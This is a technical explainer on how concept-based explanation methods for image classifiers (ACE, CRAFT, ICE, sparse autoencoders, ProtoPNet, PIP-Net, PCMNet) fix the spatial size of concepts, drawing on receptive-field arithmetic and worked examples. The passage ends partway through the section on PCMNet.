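# How large is a concept in a vision model? Fixed-size patches and regions of variable size

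## What is a concept in a vision model, and what does its size mean?

In research on explaining neural networks, a concept is a visual pattern that an image model represents and that recurs across images, such as a wheel, fur or the colour yellow. Concept-based explanation methods search a trained network for such patterns and estimate how much each one contributed to an output. They address a shortcoming of older methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered for a decision but don't show which pattern in those pixels mattered. If a dog's head is highlighted, for example, the model may have used the ears, the snout or the colour brown.

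Size matters because researchers have to look for a concept somewhere in an image and then show where it is. Many methods do one or both with a fixed-size patch, a square piece of the image whose side length the designers choose in advance and use for every concept. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) objected in *FaCT* that the concepts a network learns come in very different sizes. Whether the objection holds depends on what "the size of a concept" means, and defining that precisely requires some technical concepts.

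### Layers, activations and the feature grid

An image classifier turns pixels into one score per class ("school bus", "red fox"). A common input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total. The classifier computes the scores through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the numbers below it. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Training adjusts how the layers compute these numbers until the scores come out right, but nobody assigns a meaning to any single activation.

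In a convolutional network, the activations keep a spatial layout. Each layer slides a small window, say 3 by 3, over the array beneath it and computes a list of numbers from the contents of the window at each position. The output is a feature grid, an array of positions that each hold one such list, called an activation vector. The distance the window moves each time is called the stride, and a stride greater than one makes the next grid coarser. Many standard networks reduce a 224 by 224 image to a 7 by 7 grid, or 49 positions. In ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, each of those positions holds 2,048 numbers.

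Laying the grid over the image gives every position a square cell of its own. The arithmetic is simple, and most disputes about concept size run on it:

| Piece of a 224 × 224 image | Pixels | Share of the area |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 50,176 | 100% |
| Crop of 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 8.2% |
| One cell of a 7 × 7 grid (32 × 32) | 1,024 | 2.0% |
| One cell of a 14 × 14 grid (16 × 16) | 256 | 0.5% |

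Sides and areas are easy to mix up here. A 64-pixel crop spans 29% of the image's width but only 8.2% of its area.

### What one grid position can draw on

In most networks, a grid position describes more of the image than its 32 by 32 cell. The part of the image that can influence the position is its receptive field, and receptive fields overlap and can be far larger than cells.

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived the size for a network with a single path from input to output. If layer $l$ has a window of width $k_l$ and a stride $s_l$, the receptive field of one final position has the width

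$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i .$$

Three layers with 3 by 3 windows and stride 1 therefore give a width of 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. Every stride above 1 multiplies the contribution of all the layers after it, so the width grows fast. Araujo and colleagues computed a width of 483 pixels for ResNet-50, whose several paths need a more general algorithm. The image is only 224 pixels wide, so even a position in the corner of the grid can draw on the entire image. The receptive fields of the networks they compared ranged from 195 pixels for an AlexNet to 3,039 for an Inception-ResNet, but the overall stride was 32 for all of them. On a 224-pixel image, these networks would all have cells of about the same size, so cell size does not show how much of the image a position can use.

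Most pixels in a receptive field barely influence the output at its position, though. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) measured how much a position's output changes when one pixel changes slightly, averaged over inputs. The paper calls the region where this effect is not negligible the effective receptive field, to distinguish it from the theoretical receptive field that the formula gives.

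The effective receptive field is smaller than the theoretical one because central pixels have more paths to the output than pixels at the edge. When a one-dimensional image passes through four layers, each with a window of width 2 and all weights equal to one, the theoretical receptive field is five pixels wide. Those pixels have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths to the output, so the middle three account for 14 of the 16 paths. With more layers, these counts approach a bell curve. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical width grows linearly, so the effective field takes up a shrinking fraction of the theoretical one.

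The proof covers simplified networks, but the measurements came close to its prediction. On a log scale, the effective width grew with depth at a slope of 0.56, compared with the predicted 0.5. In a network that Luo and colleagues trained to label street scenes, the theoretical receptive field was 505 by 505 pixels, while the effective one was about 100 pixels across before training and nearly 150 after. The effective size therefore depended on training as well as architecture.

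Vision transformers, the other main design, also keep one vector per image patch. They mix information among all patches through an operation called attention, so the theoretical receptive field is the whole image after the first attention operation.

### Concepts as directions

A grid position in ResNet-50 holds 2,048 numbers, and early work tested whether each one stands for a single concept. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes Network Dissection, which compares the image areas where a single unit is most active with areas that people have labelled. Concepts can also be spread over several units, and most later methods treat a concept as a direction, meaning a fixed combination of activations that rise together. Been Kim and colleagues found such directions by collecting images that show a concept and images that do not, training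 a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and taking the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

That procedure needs a person to name the concept first. Two techniques find directions without names.

The older one is non-negative matrix factorization, or NMF. Stack $n$ activation vectors of $p$ numbers each as the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{A}$ with no negative entries. NMF looks for two much thinner matrices, also without negative entries, whose product comes close to it:

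$$\min_{\mathbf{U}\ge 0,\ \mathbf{W}\ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \mathbf{A}-\mathbf{U}\mathbf{W}^{\mathsf T}\rVert_F^2 .$$

The columns of $\mathbf{W}$ are the concept directions, and each row of $\mathbf{U}$ gives the amount of every concept in one activation vector. For example, one vector might be 0.8 of "wheel" plus 0.3 of "grass". Since no entry in either matrix can be negative, concepts can't cancel each other out, which makes them easier to interpret. Once $\mathbf{W}$ is fixed, a smaller calculation of the same kind gives the amounts for any new image.

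The designer of a method chooses what each row of $\mathbf{A}$ represents, and this choice affects the size of the image piece behind the row. In ICE, as Gupta and Narayanan describe it, each grid position supplies a row. In *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), each row is the averaged activation of an image crop. Both methods apply the same algebra to rows that represent different pieces of the image.

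The newer technique, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry serves as a concept direction. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used dictionaries of 8,192 or 16,384 entries and usually allowed 8, 16 or 32 of them to be active at once. Their SAE processes the vector at each grid position without using the neighbouring vectors.

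Some networks have something similar built in, called a prototype. This is a learned vector that the network compares with each position of its feature grid to classify the image. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) presents a classifier of this type, whose training pushes each position towards a single prototype.

### From a direction back to pixels

Researchers can't look at a direction in activation space, so to show a concept they have to get from its direction to a concept region, which is the set of pixels in one image that are said to show the concept.

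The crudest way to locate a concept in an image is to mark the grid cell where the concept is strongest. A smoother way is to map the concept's strength at all 49 positions and enlarge this 7 by 7 map to the size of the image. Instead of tracing which pixels produced a position's activation, both methods assume that it came from the pixels under that position's cell. This assumption may be wrong because the position's receptive field can extend beyond the cell.

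An attribution map tries to trace an output or a concept's activation back to the pixels by assigning each pixel a share of it. Most attribution methods approximate these shares, for example from the effect of tiny changes in the pixels, so the map may look plausible without being faithful to what the model computes. B-cos networks avoid the approximation because, for any given image, their layers combine into a single linear map, so an output is exactly a sum of pixel contributions. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues combined such a network with an SAE that has no constant terms, so that the pixel contributions also add up to the concept's activation.

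The extent of a concept can be measured from an attribution map. Its spatial size is defined as the number of highest-attribution pixels needed to cover 80% of the positive attribution, averaged over images. If five pixels hold 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10% of the positive attribution in an image, the first three reach 80%, so the spatial size in that image is 3.

### Three sizes of one concept

"The size of a concept" can now mean any of three things:

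- the piece of image from which a method learns the concept, such as a crop or a grid position;
- the piece that the method shows to the user;
- the area of evidence, meaning the pixels that the model draws on when the concept is active.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a concept with small attribution maps, which they labelled "animal eyes", and one with large maps, which they labelled "fur". Suppose, with made-up but realistic numbers, that a dog's fur fills half of a 224 by 224 image, about 25,000 pixels, and that one of its eyes measures 20 by 20 pixels, or 400. If a method learns concepts from 64 by 64 crops and illustrates them with the same crops, the learning piece and the displayed piece are each 4,096 pixels for both concepts. The eye takes up a tenth of its crop, and the rest is snout and forehead that may have nothing to do with the concept. The fur crop holds about a sixth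 of the fur. If the evidence is only the eye in one case and all the fur in the other, the areas of evidence differ by a factor of more than 60, but the user sees two squares of equal size.

A network could recognise a dog's eye partly by the snout below it, since the receptive field usually includes both. The evidence for "eye" would then cover a larger area than the eye itself. We therefore can't infer the size of the concept from the dog's anatomy alone.

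Mismatches between the displayed piece and the evidence also occur in practice. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) examined prototype networks that justify a classification by showing a small patch resembling a known part. They argued that these pictures are misleading because the prototypes localise to the entire image.

A concept's size in pixels is also separate from how general it is. Researchers use "granularity" to mean how finely an explanation divides what the model uses, whether by space (a part or the whole) or by meaning (dog or terrier). In *FaCT*, "fox head" and "animal eyes" were both among the spatially smaller concepts, but "fox head" was exclusive to two classes, while "animal eyes" appeared across many species.

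### The charge against fixed sizes

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues word their objection differently in different places. In the introduction they write that earlier methods often restrict concepts by "being limited to small patches or object parts", and they cite CRAFT, an older method called ACE that clusters image segments, and a method that adds part prototypes to a finished network. Where they present their size measurements, they object that prior work assumes "fixed sizes for every concept", and they cite CRAFT, PIP-Net and Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis's *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024), which maps the concepts in each layer of a network and the connections between them. In the appendix they repeat the point about fixed-size patches but name only CRAFT and PIP-Net.

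Criticizing concepts for being small is different from criticizing them for having a fixed size, because a method could use one large fixed size, or sizes that vary but all stay small. The *FaCT* paper also does not separate the three senses of size, and separating them gives quite different results for the methods it names.

PIP-Net fits the description best. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on it, each grid position stands for a small image region called a patch, and each patch is assigned to exactly one prototype. All prototypes therefore share the same unit of learning, although the evidence behind a position can extend well beyond its patch. CRAFT fits partly. It learns from crops and uses them to illustrate concepts, but Fel and colleagues also compute attribution maps on whole images, where the highlighted area need not match the size of a crop. *Visual Concept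 Connectome (VCC)* fits worst because its regions come from segmenting images, not from cutting them into equal squares.

If a concept's size means the size of the piece a method learns from, the criticism of fixed sizes also applies to Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' own method. Their SAE learns from the vector at one grid position at a time, for both "animal eyes" and "fur". The variation in size they report is in the attribution maps, so their case against fixed sizes has to rest on the area of evidence.

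## How do methods that explain a trained model fix the size of concepts?

A method that explains a trained network passes pieces of images through it and looks for recurring directions in the activations, without changing the network. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) showed that this search can be treated as dictionary learning, which means writing a matrix of activations as amounts multiplied by a list of directions. Clustering gives each row of the matrix a single direction, NMF allows any non-negative mixture, and an SAE allows a few entries from a long list. None of these rules involves area. The designer sets the size of a concept earlier, when choosing which piece of an image each row represents, and the method sets it again at the end, when it marks a concept region for the user.

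### Segments at three resolutions

Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE) divides an image into segments, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) applied ACE to Inception-V3, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. The paper used 50 images from each of 100 classes and divided each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to try to capture whole objects, object parts and textures. The segments cover on average 6.7%, 2% and 1.25% of the image, respectively.

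Inception-V3 takes inputs of one standard size, so ACE must fit each segment to that size before computing its activations. The paper's main text describes resizing the segment without regard to its proportions, while the appendix describes padding it with uniform grey (a pixel value of 117.5, which the network receives as zero). Fel and colleagues describe ACE as doing both. Resizing hides a segment's original size. Padding alone preserves it but leaves most of the input grey, nearly 99% for an average segment from the finest pass.

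ACE then groups the segments by the distance between their activations. Ghorbani and colleagues got their best results with 25 clusters per class. They kept the 40 segments nearest to the centre of each cluster and discarded clusters that had very few segments or whose segments came from only a few images. Each remaining cluster counts as a concept. One cluster contained two car windows, one twice as big as the other.

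The displayed size of an ACE concept can therefore vary, even between two examples of the same concept. The resolutions were fixed at 15, 50 and 80 for every class. Ghorbani and colleagues suggested tuning them for each class, because a natural scene may contain fewer concepts than a city.

### Why CRAFT replaced segments with square crops

Fel and colleagues objected to the grey fill because a convolutional network computes its activations from the whole input, including the grey area and the sharp edge where the segment meets it. So two unrelated segments could end up in one cluster partly because they have similar outlines.

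Their evidence for this is indirect. They printed concepts from ACE and CRAFT side by side for three classes and tested how much each method helps people. Participants studied a model's predictions with explanations, then predicted its output on new images without any explanation. The utility score divides their accuracy by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

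| Task | ACE | CRAFT, concepts only | CRAFT, concepts and attribution maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Types of leaves | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

CRAFT scored higher than ACE in all three tasks, although neither method helped with the foxes. But CRAFT also uses NMF instead of clustering and ranks concepts by a different measure of importance, so it is unclear from the scores how much of the difference comes from the fill.

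An experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that blank surroundings do much damage. They placed segments from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image and asked Inception-V3 to classify the result. It classified more than 80% of these collages correctly for 20 of the classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. The network can evidently respond to a segment without its natural background. The fill could still leave traces in its activations, but the experiment didn't measure this. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, nevertheless state as fact that ACE often introduces artifacts. Their method builds on CRAFT.

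A square crop contains only real pixels, so it avoids the problem of surrounding a small part with grey. But a square cuts across objects and includes whatever lies beside them, while a segment is at least meant to follow an edge. Fel and colleagues replaced the grey with the part's natural surroundings, which may have just as little to do with the concept.

### Cropping and enlarging

CRAFT starts with the images the network assigns to a class, whatever their true labels. It takes crops from them and enlarges each crop to the network's input size.

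This step fixes the size of the image pieces from which concepts are learned. The paper describes the cropping function without giving a crop size, but the software does. The example in Fel and colleagues' code package uses 64-by-64-pixel crops. Xplique, a toolbox by Fel and colleagues that also includes CRAFT, has a default crop side of 64 pixels and uses 80 in its examples. Users can change the size between runs, but within one run all concepts come from crops of the same size.

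Suppose that a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels shows a shirt button 16 pixels across, which for simplicity is square. Enlarging a 64-pixel crop to 224 pixels magnifies everything in it 3.5 times:

| | In the full image | In the enlarged crop |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the button | 16 pixels | 56 pixels |
| Share of the input's area | 1/196 (0.5%) | 1/16 (6.25%) |
| Area in cells of a 7 × 7 grid | 0.25 | 3.1 |

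This helps considerably with small objects. The button grows from a quarter of a cell to about three cells, so the network can respond to details it might have missed before.

A larger object may not fit into a crop. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025), which uses the same kind of extraction, takes 16 evenly spaced 64-pixel crops from each 224-pixel image. If these form a 4 by 4 grid that reaches the borders, neighbouring crops overlap by about 11 pixels. A 16-pixel object then lies completely inside at least one crop for about 85% of its possible positions. A 40-pixel object does so for only 27%, and an object wider than 64 pixels never fits. Most larger parts therefore enter the analysis as fragments.

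The network may also be unable to handle enlarged crops. Fel and colleagues point out that modern training already uses image crops, and *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* makes the same argument for networks trained with random resized cropping. That method usually takes crops covering 8% to 100% of the image. A 64-pixel crop covers 8.2%, which is just inside the range, although nearly all training crops are larger. A 48-pixel crop covers 4.6%, which is outside it. The argument therefore works for the default crop size but gives little support for shrinking the crops to suit a small concept.

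Even inside the range, the match is incomplete. Training with random crops rewards the network for predicting the same class at different magnifications, but it doesn't require the activations that CRAFT analyses to stay the same.

Finally, a crop limits the network's evidence to what lies inside the 64-pixel square. If a network recognises a boat partly by the water around it, it can't use the water when it is given a tight crop of the boat.

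### Pooling and factorization

The network turns each enlarged crop into a feature grid. For convolutional networks, CRAFT averages the activation vectors over all positions of the grid, an operation called global average pooling:

$$\mathbf{a}=\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\sum_{j=1}^{w}\mathbf{a}^{(i,j)} .$$

Here $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the grid, and $\mathbf{a}^{(i,j)}$ is the vector at position $(i,j)$. Averaging reduces each crop to one vector and discards where in the crop anything was. These vectors are the rows of the matrix $\mathbf{A}$, which NMF splits into amounts $\mathbf{U}$ and directions $\mathbf{W}$.

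The NMF formula has no term for area, but the rows already depend on area because they are averages over positions. Suppose the positions over the button have a strength of 1 in a "button" direction and all other positions have a strength of 0. The averaged vector then has a strength of 1/16 in that direction. A meadow that fills its crop keeps a strength of 1 because all 49 positions have that strength.

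NMF minimises squared error, which widens the difference. If the factorization leaves out the button, the squared error in that row is (1/16)² = 1/256 of the error from leaving out the meadow. Halving the share of the crop that a concept covers cuts the squared error from leaving it out to a quarter. Fel and colleagues used 25 directions in all their experiments, and with a limited number of directions, small patterns are more likely to be left out. A small pattern can still get a direction if it appears in many crops or produces strong activations. The calculation assumes that the directions don't overlap and that each position responds only to its own cell, but neither holds exactly in a real network.

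The button's surroundings fill the other 15/16 of the crop. If every button in the dataset sits on white cotton, the amounts of "button" and "cotton" rise and fall together, and NMF can describe both with one direction. Separate directions would describe the data better only if buttons also occur on other fabrics, or cotton occurs without buttons.

A small crop can capture a large concept if a fragment is enough to recognise it, as with grass. But a 64-pixel crop can hold at most about a fifth of a bus that measures 200 by 100 pixels, so no row of $\mathbf{A}$ describes the whole bus. The crops show wheels, windows and yellow panels. The network might activate the same "bus" direction for all of these, in which case NMF could find it. If the network represents the arrangement of the parts separately, for example a row of windows above two wheels, the direction for that arrangement may never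 appear in the crops.

When a concept is still hard to understand, CRAFT can repeat the factorization in an earlier layer to split the concept into sub-concepts, again using crops.

### From crops back to the full image

Once CRAFT has its directions, it no longer needs the crops. For a full image $\mathbf{x}$ with pooled activations $g(\mathbf{x})$, it keeps $\mathbf{W}$ fixed and computes the amounts $\mathbf{u}$ by non-negative least squares:

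$$\min_{\mathbf{u}\ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g(\mathbf{x})-\mathbf{u}\mathbf{W}^{\mathsf T}\rVert^2 .$$

At this step the concept can be any size, because evidence can come from anywhere in the image. But the average now runs over the whole image. In the simplified example, the button's strength falls from 1/16 in the crop to 1/196, a factor of about 12. If the meadow covers half the image, its strength falls only from 1 to 1/2.

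The amounts reveal how much of a concept an image contains, but not where it is. To find out, Fel and colleagues needed the effect of each pixel on each amount. The least-squares problem has no simple formula that one could differentiate, so they used the equations that its solution must satisfy. Write these as $F(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{a})=0$, where $\mathbf{a}=g(\mathbf{x})$ and $\mathbf{v}$ contains the amounts together with auxiliary variables for the constraint $\mathbf{u}\ge 0$. If $\mathbf{a}$ changes slightly, $\mathbf{v}$ has to change in such a way that the equations still hold. This gives

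$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{v}}{\partial \mathbf{a}}=-\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial \mathbf{v}}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \mathbf{a}},
\qquad
\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial \mathbf{x}}=\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial \mathbf{a}}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{a}}{\partial \mathbf{x}} .$$

The second equation links a concept's amount to the pixels, and standard attribution methods can use it to produce a concept attribution map. Methods that cover parts of the image and measure how the amounts change also work, and they need no derivatives. The procedure does not tie the area of the map to the area of a crop.

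Fel and colleagues produced maps with Grad-CAM, which computes a map on the feature grid and enlarges it to the size of the image. On a 7 by 7 grid, such a map can spread over the whole image, but it can't show detail much finer than a 32-pixel cell, so a 16-pixel button would appear as a blob larger than the button.

The other choice is the display threshold. By default, Xplique shows only the part of a concept's heatmap above the 90th percentile, so the coloured region covers at most about a tenth of the image, or roughly 5,000 of 50,176 pixels. That is close to the 4,096 pixels of a default crop. A map for fur may extend over half the image, but the coloured region is about the same size for fur as for an eye. Users can change the threshold, and would have to do so to compare concept sizes from these pictures.

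### Single grid positions as units

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduces ICE, a method that passes full images through the network instead of segments or crops. ICE builds a matrix in which each row is the activation vector at one grid position in one image. For a ResNet-50 with a 7 by 7 grid, 100 images give 4,900 rows of 2,048 numbers. ICE then factorizes the matrix with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF).

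Fel and colleagues criticised ICE for operating "at the level of convolutional kernels", which they said leads to localized concepts. For example, they said ICE treats grass at the bottom of an image as distinct from grass at the top. Bhusal and colleagues repeat that ICE discovers "localized concepts only".

The way ICE is built doesn't support the grass example. Zhang and colleagues stack the vectors from all positions of all images into one matrix, which has no column for position. Shuffling the rows reorders the amounts but doesn't change the best directions, because the squared error is a sum over rows. When the method processes new images, two positions with identical activation vectors receive identical amounts of every concept, wherever they lie.

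Grass at the top and bottom of an image may still have different activation vectors, because distant grass has a finer texture, the receptive field at the top may include sky, and a network can pick up position from the edges of the image. With enough directions, NMF could then separate the two. Cropping would remove the influence of the sky and the crop's place in the image, but not the difference in texture. A test would be needed to show whether ICE splits grass in practice, and Fel and colleagues don't report one for this example.

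"Localized" is fair in another sense, since one ICE row belongs to a cell that covers only 2% of the image. But the cell's receptive field extends well beyond the cell, so the row can depend on a larger area of the image than a CRAFT crop covers.

ICE also gives large concepts a smaller advantage in the factorization than pooled crops would. Under the same simplifying assumptions as before, omitting a concept that covers half as many grid positions adds half as much error, because the concept appears at full strength in half as many rows. With pooled crops, it would add a quarter as much. Objects smaller than a cell don't get the full benefit, because ICE has no enlargement step. The 16-pixel button, for example, covers only a quarter of its cell.

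For display, Zhang and colleagues take the amounts of one concept at all positions, rescale them so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and mark the area above 0.5. The marked region can be a single spot or most of the image, depending on how evenly the concept is spread. However, they select example images by the concept's average amount over all positions, which favours large regions. An image with a moderate amount of fur everywhere can outrank one with a strong response in a single cell.

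Zhang and colleagues tested whether 157 participants could match a highlighted concept to the right set of examples. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, participants were right 74.4% of the time for NMF and 66.3% for clustering, but the difference was not statistically significant. With Inception-V3, the figures were 62.6% and 44.8%, a significant difference. The clustering condition stood in for ACE, but it clustered grid positions instead of image segments, on the assumption that both lead to similar concepts. The experiment therefore compared ways of grouping activations and did not test whether segments or grid positions make better units.

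Sparse autoencoders on vision transformers can use an even smaller unit, the patch token, which is the vector the transformer stores for one image patch. PatchSAE and Archetypal SAE, both from 2025, train sparse autoencoders on these tokens. The autoencoder learns from patches of a fixed size, but a dictionary entry can be active in any number of them. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the region where an entry is active can therefore range from one patch, or 256 pixels, to the whole image.

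Such a region shows where the model stores a concept, which may not be where the evidence for it appears in the image. Attention moves information between patches, so a token over a piece of sky can carry information about the aeroplane beside it. For the same reason, a dictionary entry learned from single tokens can represent something as large as a beach scene. Patch size sets the smallest step by which a region can grow, but it does not limit what a concept can represent.

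A method can use a transformer without having patch-sized units. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* also passes 64-pixel crops through transformers, but it keeps only the class token, a vector that summarises the whole input, so each row still represents one crop.

| Method | Piece behind one row | Share of a 224 × 224 image | Can the rest of the image affect the row? |
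|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | One segment | 6.7%, 2% or 1.25% on average | No, but the grey fill can |
| CRAFT | One 64-pixel crop | 8.2% | No |
| ICE on a 7 × 7 grid | One grid position | 2.0% | Yes |
| SAE on 16-pixel patches | One patch token | 0.5% | Yes |

### How well the maps defend the crops

One argument for CRAFT is that its crops are only samples of a concept, so their size doesn't limit the concept's size. CRAFT learns a direction from crops, but the concept attribution map on a full image may cover any area, just as a botanist who has learned what moss looks like from small squares can recognise a whole hillside of it.

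This answers the criticism by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues only as it concerns the area of the evidence. CRAFT does not assume that "fur" and "animal eyes" draw on the same number of pixels when the network classifies a full image. The maps also seem to help people. Adding them to CRAFT's concepts raised the utility score for huskies and wolves and, slightly, for leaves, but not for foxes. Since the maps add information about location as well as size, these gains don't show that people benefited from seeing concepts at different sizes.

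The defence works best for textures such as moss, grass and fur, where any fragment is representative of the whole. It is weaker for small parts, because pooling reduces their share of each row before NMF chooses the directions, and their surroundings may become part of the concept. If "button" and "cotton" share a direction, a map computed afterwards will highlight both. The region would then be large because of the crop, even though the map itself has no size limit.

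The defence fails for concepts that depend on a large arrangement of parts, unless fragments of the arrangement activate the same direction as the whole. An attribution map can only show directions that the factorization has found. If none of CRAFT's 25 directions represents the whole bus, the maps will show the wheels, the windows and the yellow paint separately, however much of the image the maps cover.

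## How do networks built on prototypes or named concepts fix the region they use?

CRAFT and ICE leave the network they explain unchanged, so a badly chosen crop can spoil the explanation but not the prediction. Other classifiers have concepts built in. They score how strongly an image shows each concept, then combine those scores into a score for each class. A network of this kind that can only detect concepts in regions of one size is limited in its predictions as well as its explanations.

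Prototype networks learn their concepts during training and illustrate them with pieces of training images. Concept bottleneck models start from named concepts, such as "long beak".

### ProtoPNet and the single grid position

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That*. It justifies a classification by showing that part of a new image resembles part of a training image. They trained it on photographs of 200 bird species, cropped to the bird. A convolutional network turns each photograph into a 7 by 7 feature grid, and ProtoPNet learns ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in total.

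In the experiments, every prototype had the shape of one grid position. The design also allows larger prototypes, for example 2 by 2 positions, but all prototypes in a network would still have the same shape.

ProtoPNet compares prototype $\mathbf{p}_j$ with the vector $\mathbf{z}$ at each grid position and keeps only the best match:

$$s_j=\max_{\mathbf{z}}\ \log\frac{\lVert\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}_j\rVert^2+\epsilon} .$$

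The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when the two vectors are identical. In one example from the paper, a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 for the prototype of its own species' head and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. For each species, a final layer multiplies all 2,000 scores by learned weights and adds them up.

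Because the formula takes a maximum, a pattern's area doesn't affect its score. CRAFT's averaging removed most of the shirt button's strength, but here a single matching position is enough for the full score. The disadvantage is that a wing covering ten positions scores no higher than its best-matching position. The score doesn't reflect whether ten neighbouring positions together form a wing, unless the vector at one of them already contains this information.

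The training objective doesn't make a prototype match the extent of a part. One term rewards the network if at least one position in each image is close to a prototype of the correct species. Another pushes positions away from the prototypes of other species. Both terms depend only on the closest match, not on how many positions match.

During training, ProtoPNet also replaces each prototype with the nearest activation vector from a training image of the same species. Each prototype is then the vector at one position in a real photograph, so the network can illustrate it with that photograph instead of generating a picture.

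To show a match, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the image and draws a box around the strongest area. The size of this box can vary, even though the size of the prototype is fixed. Suppose one position has a high similarity, all others have zero, and the enlargement interpolates linearly. The similarity then falls to half its peak 16 pixels from the centre of the cell, so a box drawn at that level is 32 pixels wide. Three equally strong positions in a row would give a box 96 pixels wide.

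### PIP-Net and competition between prototypes

Nauta and colleagues designed PIP-Net to stop a single prototype from representing things that look different to people. They illustrated the problem with clip art in which children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog. ProtoPNet pulls images of one class towards the same prototypes, so it could learn a single prototype for both the sun and the dog.

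In PIP-Net, each number in a grid position's activation vector belongs to one prototype, and the network stores no separate prototype vectors. It rescales the numbers at each position to add up to 1, so a higher number for one prototype leaves less for the others. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a version for chest X-rays that has 768 prototypes at every position.

PIP-Net's training encourages each position to match a single prototype. The network receives two altered versions of the same image, and the loss at each position is $-\log(\mathbf{z}'\cdot\mathbf{z}'')$, where $\mathbf{z}'$ and $\mathbf{z}''$ are the two versions' vectors at that position. If both versions give 0.9 to one prototype and 0.1 to another, the loss is about 0.20. If both split evenly between the two prototypes, the loss rises to 0.69, even though the two versions agree perfectly.

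This makes it hard to represent concepts of different sizes in the same place. A bird's eye is also part of its head, but a position over the eye can't count fully as both "eye" and "head". A "head" prototype would have to be the strongest prototype at another position, perhaps the crown, and PIP-Net would then illustrate it with a patch that leaves out the eye.

For each prototype, PIP-Net keeps only the highest value found at any position in the image. A class score is the sum of these values, each multiplied by a weight that can't be negative. If two prototypes are present at 0.9 and 0.8 and have weights of 2 and 1 for a class, they add 2.6 to its score. A second loss prevents the network from using one prototype everywhere by requiring every prototype to appear at least once in each batch of training images. The loss doesn't otherwise depend on how often a prototype appears, because some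 things, such as sky, are naturally common. Both the class score and this loss use only a prototype's highest value in each image, so neither depends on how much of the image the sky fills.

PIP-Net illustrates each prototype with the image patch where it is strongest. Both the unit and the patch shown have a fixed size, so a prototype for sky appears in a patch as large as the one for an eye. *Personalized Interpretability* reports that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes that have no clear meaning. The fixed patch size may contribute to this, and so may prototypes that mix several patterns.

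### Why a displayed patch can mislead

The patch marks the position with the highest score, but that position's receptive field may cover the whole image. The vector behind a box around a beak may therefore also depend on the eye, the breast and the branch below. Copying prototypes from training images doesn't solve this, because each copied vector also depends on its whole receptive field.

Carmichael and colleagues objected to such pictures because of this mismatch. But most pixels in a receptive field have little influence, so the evidence for a prototype may come from a region larger than the patch but smaller than the image.

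Researchers can test whether a patch covers the whole region a prototype uses by changing pixels outside it and checking whether the prototype's score changes or its best match moves. For example, if hiding the branch a bird is sitting on lowers the score of a beak prototype, the patch was too small. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) checks and improves such visualisations.

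Carmichael and colleagues proposed limiting the receptive field through the network's architecture. If a position can't use anything outside its patch, the patch accurately shows what the position could have used. But the patch also limits how much of the image can count as evidence for a concept, so all concepts at that layer have the same maximum size. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues object to this restriction.

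### Prototypes with flexible regions

Donnelly, Barnett and Chen's Deformable ProtoPNet (2022) makes the region more flexible by building each prototype from several smaller parts that can shift relative to each other from image to image. A prototype for a bird can spread out when the bird opens its wings. This helps with changes in pose, but each prototype still has a fixed number of parts, so a large region gets no more parts than a small one.

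Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) described PCMNet, a network that learns its regions, in *Beyond Patches*. They argued that fixed patches make prototypes unstable for large regions, while very small patches contain too little context to be meaningful.

PCMNet divides the feature grid among $K$ parts plus a remainder for the background and anything else that belongs to no part. At each position $a$, the network assigns a share $M_p(a)$ to every part, and the shares add up to 1:

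$$\sum_{p=1}^{K+1} M_p(a)=1 .$$

A car door can have high shares at many grid positions and a headlight at only a few. To describe a part, PCMNet multiplies the activation vector at each position by the part's share there, applies a convolution and averages the result over the grid.

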